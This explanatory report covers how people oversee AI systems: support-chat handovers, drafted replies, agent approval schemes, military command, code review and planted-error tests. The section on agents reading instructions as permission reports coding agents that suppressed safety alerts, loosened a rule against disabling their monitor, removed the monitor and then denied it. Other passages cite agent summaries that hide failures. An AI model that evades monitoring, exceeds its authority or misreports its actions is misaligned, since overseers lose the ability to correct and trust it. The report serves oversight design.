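| Algorithm flagged a problem beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
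| Algorithm flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.93 points lower | 6 percentage points higher |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 points lower | 3.2 percentage points lower (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.86 points lower | No clear difference |

The durations in the table differ from the published figures because Wang and colleagues quote logarithmic coefficients as percentages, such as a 64.6 per cent fall when nobody took over. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.

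Workers could rescue a chat when the AI agent had reached its limits, though this took longer than handling it from the start. They did much worse when they took over after the algorithm had detected frustration. These takeovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, against 10.0 after a technical failure) and did less to find information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers tried less hard because they thought the chat could not be rescued.

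Timing is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, not the moment of takeover. The matching accounted for factors such as problem type and customer history, but could not identify the control-group customers who would have lost patience with an AI agent. Some of the low ratings may therefore come from customers who were harder to please from the start. Earlier takeovers also can't solve the whole problem. When nobody took over, ratings fell by 0.86 points even though customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the AI agent's communication style.

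Even so, a firm has good reason to hand over a chat before the customer gets angry. The machinery firm could pass a chat to an engineer after one failed repair suggestion, or as soon as the customer asks for a person. Engineers would then get more chats, so the firm has to check that someone is free to take them. Taobao's workers had about three chats open at once, which made it hard to watch any of them closely.

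Some workers could supervise full time and notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and might lose touch with ordinary cases. Researcher Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu suggests in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* giving these supervisors extra training, incentives and recognition.

### Who should start the answer

AI systems have had better results when they only suggest replies and a person talks to the customer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support staff at a large company that sells business software. An AI system that used GPT-3 showed its suggestions only to the staff, who could accept, edit or ignore them. It gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

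Staff with access to the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour, and less skilled and less experienced staff resolved 30 per cent more. The most skilled staff gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Customer satisfaction hardly changed, but customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. The company introduced the tool gradually instead of assigning it at random, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that from a randomised trial.

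Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment on Taobao in early 2024 with 5,940 staff who had less than a year's experience. Access to the tool's suggestions raised ratings by 0.04 points and shortened chats by 1.1 per cent, but did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The tool lowered the ratings of staff who had been in the top fifth before the experiment, and more of their customers came back.

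Taobao's ratings rose slightly when AI made suggestions to staff, and fell by 0.41 points in chats where it talked to customers. The two experiments involved different workers and chats, so the difference between the results does not measure the value of having a person talk to customers. Still, the results suggest that a firm should try having AI make suggestions to staff before letting it talk to customers directly.

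An organisation can choose who starts according to the message and the member of staff:

- For a routine question with a known answer, such as how to return a product, the AI system can draft and a person can pass the draft on or rewrite it.
- If the message leaves out something important, the professional should start, because the drafts in Seegmiller and colleagues' study so rarely asked questions.
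- Highly skilled staff could call up a suggestion when they want one, instead of seeing one in every conversation.

### Whether to tell the recipient

A professional's involvement can make people more willing to follow AI advice, even if the professional has not improved it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at a German savings bank. Bankers saw an AI system's advice on investing in personal loans and made the final decision on what to recommend. Their changes did not reduce the average quality of the advice.

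The researchers then gave advice to customers (137, according to HEC Paris) who had already made a first decision. One group received the AI system's advice. A second received the bankers' version and learned that AI had helped produce it. A third received the same version without any mention of AI.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had the final say, especially on riskier investments. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. In an online follow-up experiment, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust, and found no evidence that people expected better advice from a banker and an AI system together. The savings bank's customers benefited from following the advice, but the same trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad. People also give an unchecked AI draft this extra trust when a professional passes it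 on.

Patients are unlikely to notice that AI drafted a message. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, patients could not tell AI replies from human ones for 76 per cent of messages. In another, 1,455 people preferred AI-drafted replies to physicians' replies. Their satisfaction fell slightly when they learned that AI was involved, and they preferred the shortest disclosure statement. In a third, readers found replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human-written.

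Telling patients that AI drafted a doctor's message is probably the better default. Patients know things about themselves that the doctor may have forgotten, and someone who knows that AI drafted a reply may be quicker to question a sentence that doesn't fit. Telling them also seems to lower their satisfaction only slightly. A hospital might still prefer to say nothing, since the doctor is responsible for the message either way and a label could put patients off good advice. If it does tell them, one line such as "AI drafted this reply and your doctor checked it" is enough. The hospital can add that line only to messages a doctor has checked, so it can't add it automatically whenever someone clicks "send".

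## Commanding AI agents that act over many steps

A doctor who discards an AI-drafted message loses only a minute or two, because nothing has reached the patient. An AI agent, however, may have changed something before anyone sees its work. Suppose the machinery firm's head of service wants the help-desk software to keep each case open until the customer confirms that the pump works, instead of closing it after seven days without a message. A coding agent could read the program, rewrite part of it, test it, correct the customer records and put the new version into use.

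One person can approve a finished draft all at once because it contains everything that will take effect. But an agent's work consists of dozens of small choices, such as which cases count as open, and later choices build on earlier ones. Some choices, such as sending an email, have effects that nobody can reverse. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring software identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done.

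The engineer may also see only the agent's summary. A summary such as "Cases now stay open until the customer confirms" could be accurate and still leave out that the agent reopened 3,000 old cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and recommends checking such summaries against the log of what the agent did.

### Four ways to approve an agent's work

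In this invented example, the agent takes 60 actions to change the help-desk software:

| Action | Number | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching the program | 30 | Nothing to undo |
| Editing a separate copy of the program | 14 | Yes |
| Running tests | 10 | Nothing to undo |
| Installing software packages | 2 | Usually, but a harmful package could do damage first |
| Adding the edits to the shared program | 1 | Yes |
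| Changing live customer records | 1 | Only with a backup |
| Putting the new version into use | 1 | Yes, but it may already have affected customers |
| Emailing customers about their open cases | 1 | No |

Suppose also that when the agent changes the customer records, it mistakenly selects 3,000 cases from the past five years instead of the 120 that are open. It would then email all 3,000 customers.

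**Approving every action** requires the engineer to respond to 60 requests. The 58th is the change to the records. After approving 57 harmless actions, the engineer may well approve this one without noticing how many records it affects.

**Approving a plan** takes two approvals from the engineer in this case, one before the agent starts and one for a revision when the agent finds that warranty claims use the same closing rule. The plan's step "update the open cases and email those customers" is correct, so the engineer has no reason to object. The agent makes the mistake only when it carries out the step.

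**Approving only listed actions** takes five approvals if the firm lists installing packages, changing live records, releasing a new version and contacting customers. The engineer is more likely to notice the mistake, provided the request shows how many records will change. The weakness is that the agent needs no approval for anything the firm forgot to list.

**Setting limits and auditing later** requires no approvals. The firm lets the agent install packages already in use elsewhere in the company, change up to 200 records after making a backup, and release a version that an engineer can quickly withdraw. The agent may not contact customers, so an engineer sends the email. The engineer audits the log the next day. The 200-record limit blocks the change to 3,000 records, but it would have allowed a change to 150 wrong ones, which the engineer would discover only in the audit.

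The number of approvals matters more as the firm gives agents more work. If one engineer has six hours a day for 20 such tasks, the time works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Approvals per task | Approvals per day | Time for each | Likely result of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 60 | 1,200 | 18 seconds | The engineer may miss it |
| Plan | 2 | 40 | 9 minutes | The plan looks right, and 3,000 customers get an email |
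| Listed actions | 5 | 100 | 3.6 minutes | The engineer probably sees 3,000 instead of 120 |
| Limits with audit | 0 | 0 | 18 minutes per audit | The limit blocks it |

The firm can combine these arrangements. For this task, an engineer could approve the plan, its revision and the email, and rely on enforced limits for everything else. Each of these three approvals requires some thought. OpenAI also advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because its monitoring can miss problems.

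Setting limits on an agent and auditing its work later protects the firm less than keeping a human on the loop, because nobody is watching while the agent works. This makes it a poor choice for any action that would do serious harm before the audit.

### How supervising agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents weaken the attention and skills people need to supervise them.

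They argue that someone who uses an agent wants to finish a task but also has to judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent keeps asking for permission, and most requests are harmless, so the user develops approval fatigue and stops reading them closely. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can check them.

A reliable agent creates a different problem, because the user has little to do, loses track of the work, and is badly prepared to take over when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less ready for the cases it can't handle. Over time, the operator may also lose the skill to do the task.

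Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's quick approval rewards the agent as much as a careful decision does. The agent could then learn to produce confident, simplified plans that people approve without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

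This position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation, small early studies and users' own accounts. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is only indirect evidence about supervising an agent. The paper makes a good case that the danger is real but doesn't estimate how quickly an overseer's catch rate falls.

The proposed remedies fall to both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can:

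- have the agent ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement;
- group related changes so that the user can review them together;
- use software to check anything that doesn't require judgement;
- offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation;
- ask a question before a high-stakes approval, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long jobs into shifts and have staff do some of the work without AI. They can also keep approvals away from anyone who benefits from them. At the machinery firm, the head of service wants the new help-desk software by Friday, so someone else should approve the change to the customer records.

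Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The objection is still partly right, because an engineer who skims requests to read a file but slows down for a database change has adapted sensibly. Adaptation fails when a dangerous request looks like a harmless one, as it might if both appear in the same small box with the same button.

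Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree with critics that better explanations and logs help, but argue that these won't solve the problem because reading them takes attention that is already in short supply. They also respond to the objection that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary, saying that nobody has yet built agents reliable enough for that.

### What the records of software firms show

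Software firms keep detailed records of who wrote and reviewed each change, so they offer some of the best evidence on what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI.

By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of the changes as AI-authored. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI but can't tell how much of the remaining growth AI caused.

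The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of changes rose faster. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the code was good, because a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. The measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

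Review changed much more:

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Software reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, roughly three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment.

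This looks like approval fatigue, but the study can't establish that. Reviewers may have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, and some may have reasonably left routine checks to the software. Reviewers had too many changes of every kind, and they didn't give AI-authored ones less attention than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to receive a human review and drew about 9 per cent more human comments.

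*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in comments across 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the other changes throughout the period, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use. The comparison is imperfect because some of the other changes probably also used AI without leaving a trace.

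AI can write most of a company's code while people remain involved in most of the changes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, which developers then review. That figure does not measure how carefully they review it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, which could mean anything from one instruction to hours of work.

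*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure compares the two models under the same tests and does not measure what users noticed or stopped.

None of these figures measures how often users approve an agent's requests or interrupt its work. A firm can count both in its own logs, but the counts are hard to interpret. A high approval rate is as ambiguous as it is for loan officers who usually follow a credit score. Interruptions might increase because the agent is getting worse or because users are watching it more closely. To tell the difference, someone has to check a sample of the approved actions.

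### Delegating within limits

If people can't give enough attention to every action, they can do more of the thinking before the agent starts. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass propose this for military robots. They contrast it with "meaningful human control", in which an operator supervises a system closely enough to intervene. They argue that such close control wastes the speed of an autonomous system and fails when an enemy jams the connection. Many armies already solve the same problem with human subordinates through mission command, in which orders state the purpose and limits but not the method.

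In their fictional example, a commander asks an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and gives the vehicle three instructions:

- Put concealment ahead of speed.
- Report immediately if the risk of detection rises above normal limits.
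- Send a notification with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down. This adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so the vehicle doesn't need permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't arrive. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

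Hepworth and his co-authors regard this as mission command working well, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when circumstances changed. But the commander's approval came too late to be a real decision. The order also didn't specify whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer after sending its recommendation, or what it should do without a connection. If the detour had led into an ambush, it would have been hard to say whether the vehicle had disobeyed.

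*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests settling such questions in advance with a military "advance control directive", which would record what an autonomous system may do in future situations. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to choose. Before signing the directive, commanders would work through simulations, slowed down for systems that act too fast for people to follow and sped up for those that do little for long periods. This would give commanders time to deliberate, but they could authorise actions only in situations they had thought of.

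In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose adjusting the levels of autonomy to the mission and its risks, with a mandatory human check whenever a situation passes a defined threshold. They argue that risk rises when people become less engaged, not simply because a system is more autonomous.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want agents to work within limits, but the two sides differ on what the person should do while the agent works. Delegation reduces approval fatigue because the commander makes only a few decisions. It does less to keep the commander informed. A commander who hears from the vehicle only when it is in trouble has to make the hardest decision knowing little about what led up to it. None of these military proposals includes a field test showing that commanders make such decisions well.

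### When an agent reads an instruction as permission

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its own agents, while doing ordinary work, had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both cases.

In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat application while it collected information there. The agent eventually applied this rule to automatic safety alerts too and suppressed them, so the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody was alerted. The researcher had probably only meant to stop the agent from disturbing colleagues.

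In the second case, an agent had a clear instruction never to disable its monitor. When it handed part of the job to another agent, it restated the requirement more loosely, and both agents then took the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

OpenAI has not determined whether the agents disabled their safety monitors because they followed instructions too zealously or because they tended to evade monitoring, according to the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Clearer instructions would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. One of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model with fewer serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, so a better average record does not remove the need for firm limits.

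Like the vehicle that took the detour, these agents acted on their own interpretation of how much their instructions allowed. The vehicle's interpretation suited its commander and the agents' did not suit OpenAI, but neither order specified which limits the system could set aside to finish the job.

The cases also weaken the case for relying on routine monitoring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a group that evaluates AI models, included 25 incidents in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived someone. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of them because, when it wrote its assessment, none of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased their logs. Firms can no longer assume that monitoring will stay on, so they have to protect it separately from the agent's other work.

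OpenAI has since updated the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. Zorz reports that the company also plans to require evidence that monitoring is adequate for each type of work its agents start, and to shut down any work that does not meet this requirement.

### Writing the agent's orders

The machinery firm can put the agent's authority in writing before the agent uses the help-desk software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The order below covers all four and specifies what the military example and OpenAI's cases left unclear.

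| Part of the order | Instruction for the help-desk task |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep each case open until the customer confirms that the pump works |
| Data | Read the program and the records of open cases, but no payment details |
| Inferences | Treat a case as closed only if the customer has confirmed the repair, and do not infer this from silence |
| Tools and actions | Edit a copy, run tests, install packages already in use, change up to 200 records after a backup, and release a version that an engineer can withdraw |
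| Approval needed | The plan, any change to it, and any message to customers |
| Fixed limits | Never change monitoring, alerts or logs, even if this would help to finish the task |
| Reporting triggers | Tell the engineer if a change would affect more than 200 records, or if another process depends on the closing rule |
| If nobody replies | Leave the live system as it is and wait |
| Other agents | Pass on these limits word for word, and never grant wider authority |
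| End of authority | When the new version is in use, or after two days |

An agent can break written limits, just as a drafting model can, so the firm should enforce as many of them as possible with software the agent cannot change. If the agent's account has no access to the email system, the agent cannot use it to email customers, even if it misinterprets the rule about contacting them. The database can also reject any request to change more than 200 records.

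What an agent should do when nobody replies depends on whether waiting or acting without permission would do more harm. If the agent reaches a limit at two in the morning, the help desk can keep its old software until an engineer arrives at eight. A wounded soldier may not survive a six-hour wait, so the commander's order might let the vehicle take a detour of up to 10 per cent if it loses contact. The commander would then have authorised a 7 per cent detour before the vehicle left.

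## Testing whether the person still decides

Written limits, authority tables and review screens set out what people should decide. Six months later, the machinery firm's engineers may be approving whatever the AI system drafts, although nobody has changed a rule. The firm can check for this in five ways:

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | That a review was too short to include the required checks | That a longer review was careful |
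| Override rate | The largest share of errors that reviewers could be catching, if the firm knows the AI system's error rate | Whether the overrides were right |
| Independent second readings | How many real errors remain after review | Errors that both readers make |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for those kinds of error | How often the AI system makes such errors, or how many correct drafts reviewers spoil |
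| Interviews and drills | Whether staff can refuse, and what happens when they do | How many errors they catch |

### Time per item and override rate

The firm probably already has the data for the first two tests in its logs. Its engineers need about six minutes to review a draft properly. If half of the reviews take less than 50 seconds, the engineers can't have checked the sources in those reviews. A nine-minute review doesn't show that the engineer checked them, because the engineer may have been on the phone. Comparing review times for different kinds of draft is more informative. If engineers spend as long on a delivery date as on a restart procedure, they are probably not checking either closely. Engineers who know the firm is timing them may leave drafts open for longer, so the firm should use the times to find overloaded queues, not to grade people.

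The override rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate. Suppose that engineers override 2 per cent of drafts and that 8 per cent of drafts are wrong. Of 1,000 drafts, 80 are wrong and the engineers override 20. Even if every override fixed a wrong draft, they caught only a quarter of the errors:

Highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ AI error rate = 2 ÷ 8 = 25 per cent

The true figure is probably lower. If 9 of the 20 overrides changed drafts that were already correct, the engineers caught 11 errors out of 80, or about 14 per cent.

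A high override rate doesn't show that engineers are catching errors. If 80 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, engineers who override 8 per cent could, in the worst case, have changed 80 correct drafts and approved all 80 wrong ones. The highest possible catch rate for a given override rate also depends on the error rate, which the firm has to estimate. If only 4 per cent of drafts are wrong, a 2 per cent override rate allows a catch rate of up to 50 per cent. The firm should count only changes of substance, since an engineer who adds the customer's name to a draft hasn't overridden anything.

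### Independent second readings

To estimate the error rate, the firm can have a second engineer answer a random sample of customers' questions without seeing the drafts or the first engineer's decisions. The second engineer then compares each answer with the draft and the first engineer's decision, and a third person settles any disagreement.

Suppose the sample contains 300 replies that went to customers, and 12 of them are wrong. The error rate is 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 7 per cent. In the earlier cost comparison, engineers who wrote their own replies got 3 per cent wrong, so this sample is too small to establish whether the error rate is higher with review.

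Second readings find the errors that the AI system actually makes, but they take a long time. To see how engineers handled 60 real errors at an 8 per cent error rate, the firm would need to read about 750 drafts. At 24 minutes for a full answer, that is 300 hours of work. Reading only the overrides takes much less time. The firm can read twenty of them in eight hours and learn how many were right.

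Both readers can also make the same mistake. If the manual gives the wrong torque, two careful engineers will approve it. Complaints and returned parts may reveal such errors, but only after the errors have done some damage.

### Planted errors

The firm can collect 60 errors faster by making them itself. Someone puts one known mistake in each of 60 correct drafts and mixes the drafts into the queue. If the engineers catch 42 of the 60, the catch rate is 70 per cent.

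The true rate could be higher or lower, because 60 is a small number. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the likely range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.70), n is the number of planted errors (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 57 to 80 per cent. If the firm repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

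This range is too wide to decide whether engineers should review drafts or write the replies themselves. On the cost comparison's figures, review led to fewer errors if engineers caught more than 74 per cent of wrong drafts, and 74 lies inside the interval. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side of the estimate would take roughly 320 planted errors.

Since an average can hide a weakness, the firm should also calculate an interval for each kind of error. If half of the planted errors were wrong values and half were missing steps, the catch rates from the seal repair example would give these results:

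| Kind of error | Caught | Catch rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Missing step | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33–67% |
| All | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57–80% |

These intervals account only for chance. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high however many the firm plants, so the firm should plant copies of mistakes that second readings have found. The calculation also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If one tired engineer accounts for 12 of the 18 misses, the result reflects that engineer more than the arrangement, and the uncertainty is larger than calculated.

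### Planting errors safely

In this test, 18 wrong drafts got past the engineers. None of them must reach a customer, so the software should hold every planted draft after the engineer's decision and send the original correct reply instead. The firm should first test this hold with harmless mistakes, such as a wrong office address, because it can fail.

Planted errors are unsuitable for some work. In an emergency department, a doctor who spends two minutes on an invented bleed has two minutes less for a real patient. The hospital can use old scans in a separate session instead, although doctors who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual. Planted errors are also unsuitable for records that other staff might act on before the errors are corrected.

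The test involves some deception, because the engineers can't know which drafts contain planted errors. The firm can still tell them in advance that it plants errors, roughly how many, and what it does with the results. It should reveal each planted error right after the engineer decides on the draft, so that the engineer learns from it. Airports use a similar method: software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener which ones were fake.

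The test results shouldn't affect anyone's pay or lead to discipline. Engineers who fear being caught missing an error will reject any draft they doubt, so they will catch more errors during the test but also reject more correct drafts.

Planting too many errors also distorts the result. If one draft in five contains a planted error, the share of wrong drafts rises from 8 per cent to more than a quarter, and the engineers will probably look harder than they normally would. If one in 50 does, the share rises to just under 10 per cent, but at 120 drafts a day the firm needs 25 working days to plant 60 errors.

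### Asking whether staff can refuse

If nobody has refused a draft in six months, the AI system may be very good, or the engineers may be afraid of holding up the queue. Interviews can help show which. "When did you last refuse a draft, and what happened next?" is a better question than "Do you feel able to refuse?" because the engineer has to name an event, which the firm can check. Someone outside the engineers' management chain should ask it.

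Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, propose surveys on how often people override an AI system and how often they defer to it. They also propose that researchers observe people in their everyday work, which should help where staff describe the official procedure instead of what they usually do. Neither method measures what share of the AI's errors people catch. The physicians who missed two thirds of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages still trusted the drafts, so interviewing them would not have revealed the problem.

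A drill tests authority more directly. The firm can ask the engineer on duty on a Saturday night to suspend AI drafting, and time how long it takes. Crick argues that the people affected by a decision also need notice, reasons and an effective way to challenge it. To test the last of these, the firm could have a colleague pose as a customer who disputes a reply, and see whether the complaint reaches anyone who can change the answer.

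### Whether people lose the skill

A reviewer who could once have written the answer may gradually lose that ability. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

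Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the researchers then looked only at colonoscopies performed without it, by 19 experienced doctors, in the three months before and the three months after:

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

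The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and there was still a drop after the researchers allowed for other differences. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, which surprised the researchers because they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

After the centres introduced the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, so doctors weren't reserving it for difficult patients. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or season may have affected the result. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

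Other results suggest that AI can help doctors build skill rather than lose it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. They were also still learning, and learners may gain from seeing more growths pointed out, whereas Budzyń and colleagues studied people who already had the skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

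The evidence is therefore too thin to say how much skill people lose, or how quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that evidence is scarce on both improvement and loss over time. An organisation that needs its staff to be able to work without AI should do its own measurements of skill loss.

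A test of unaided performance needs to cover a group or a long period. The 19 Polish doctors averaged only about 42 colonoscopies each before the change and 34 after it, so a doctor who found adenomas in 12 of 42 colonoscopies and then in 8 of 34 might have had bad luck. Hospitals could also track the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure used by Norway's national endoscopy registry. The machinery firm could have every engineer write ten replies a month without a draft and include these in the second readings.

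### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. That claim was false and came from an AI chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

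Several people handled the claim before anyone checked it. The table follows the summary by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and a dagger (†) marks an inference:

| Who | What they did | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst at Special Operations Command | Asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report | The intelligence behind the chatbot's answer† |
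| Commanders | Treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship | The report, unless they asked for the material behind it† |
| Boarding team and aircrews | Got ready to board; aircraft were already in the air | Probably nothing about the cargo until they were on board† |
| Officials who looked again just before the operation | Found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and halted the operation | The underlying intelligence |

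The chatbot had combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, so its answer would have been hard to check quickly. The analyst missed the error, and the second use of AI made it harder for anyone else to notice, because the result looked like any other intelligence report. The commanders had full authority to refuse the operation but apparently no sign that they should. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their sources were. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

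Working conditions may have helped the error spread. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, analysts face growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that similar errors had happened before, and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies targets.

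A person stopped the operation by going back to the evidence, as a second reader would. Whether human oversight succeeded depends on why the officials looked. If the military always re-examines the underlying intelligence before boarding a ship, the last safeguard worked, but if someone was just curious, the next false report may get through. Keating notes that it is unclear from CNN's report how the error was discovered.

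The account also relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to CNN's requests for comment. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and an earlier strike on Minab, in Iran.

An intelligence service can act on the likely causes without waiting for the answer. It can require writers to mark every claim in a report that came from an AI system and link it to its source. Someone who did not write the report would then have to read that source before any armed operation. The service can test this rule by planting false reports in exercises. Planting one in live intelligence would be reckless, because aircraft might take off before anyone revealed the test.

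### Blame without control

When something goes wrong, the person who approved an AI output is an easy target for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation and society, named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

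One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut while coolant escaped through it, and much of the early blame fell on them.

The analyst in the ship case is a less clear example. It is a mistake to turn a chatbot's answer into an intelligence report without checking it. But an inquiry that looked only at this mistake would miss the pressure for speed, the earlier errors and the lack of a common standard, and the next analyst would work under the same conditions.

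Test results can help assign blame more fairly. If engineers catch only half of the missing steps planted in their drafts, an engineer who misses a real one has done no worse than colleagues usually do. The firm knew about this weakness and kept the arrangement, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided to keep it.

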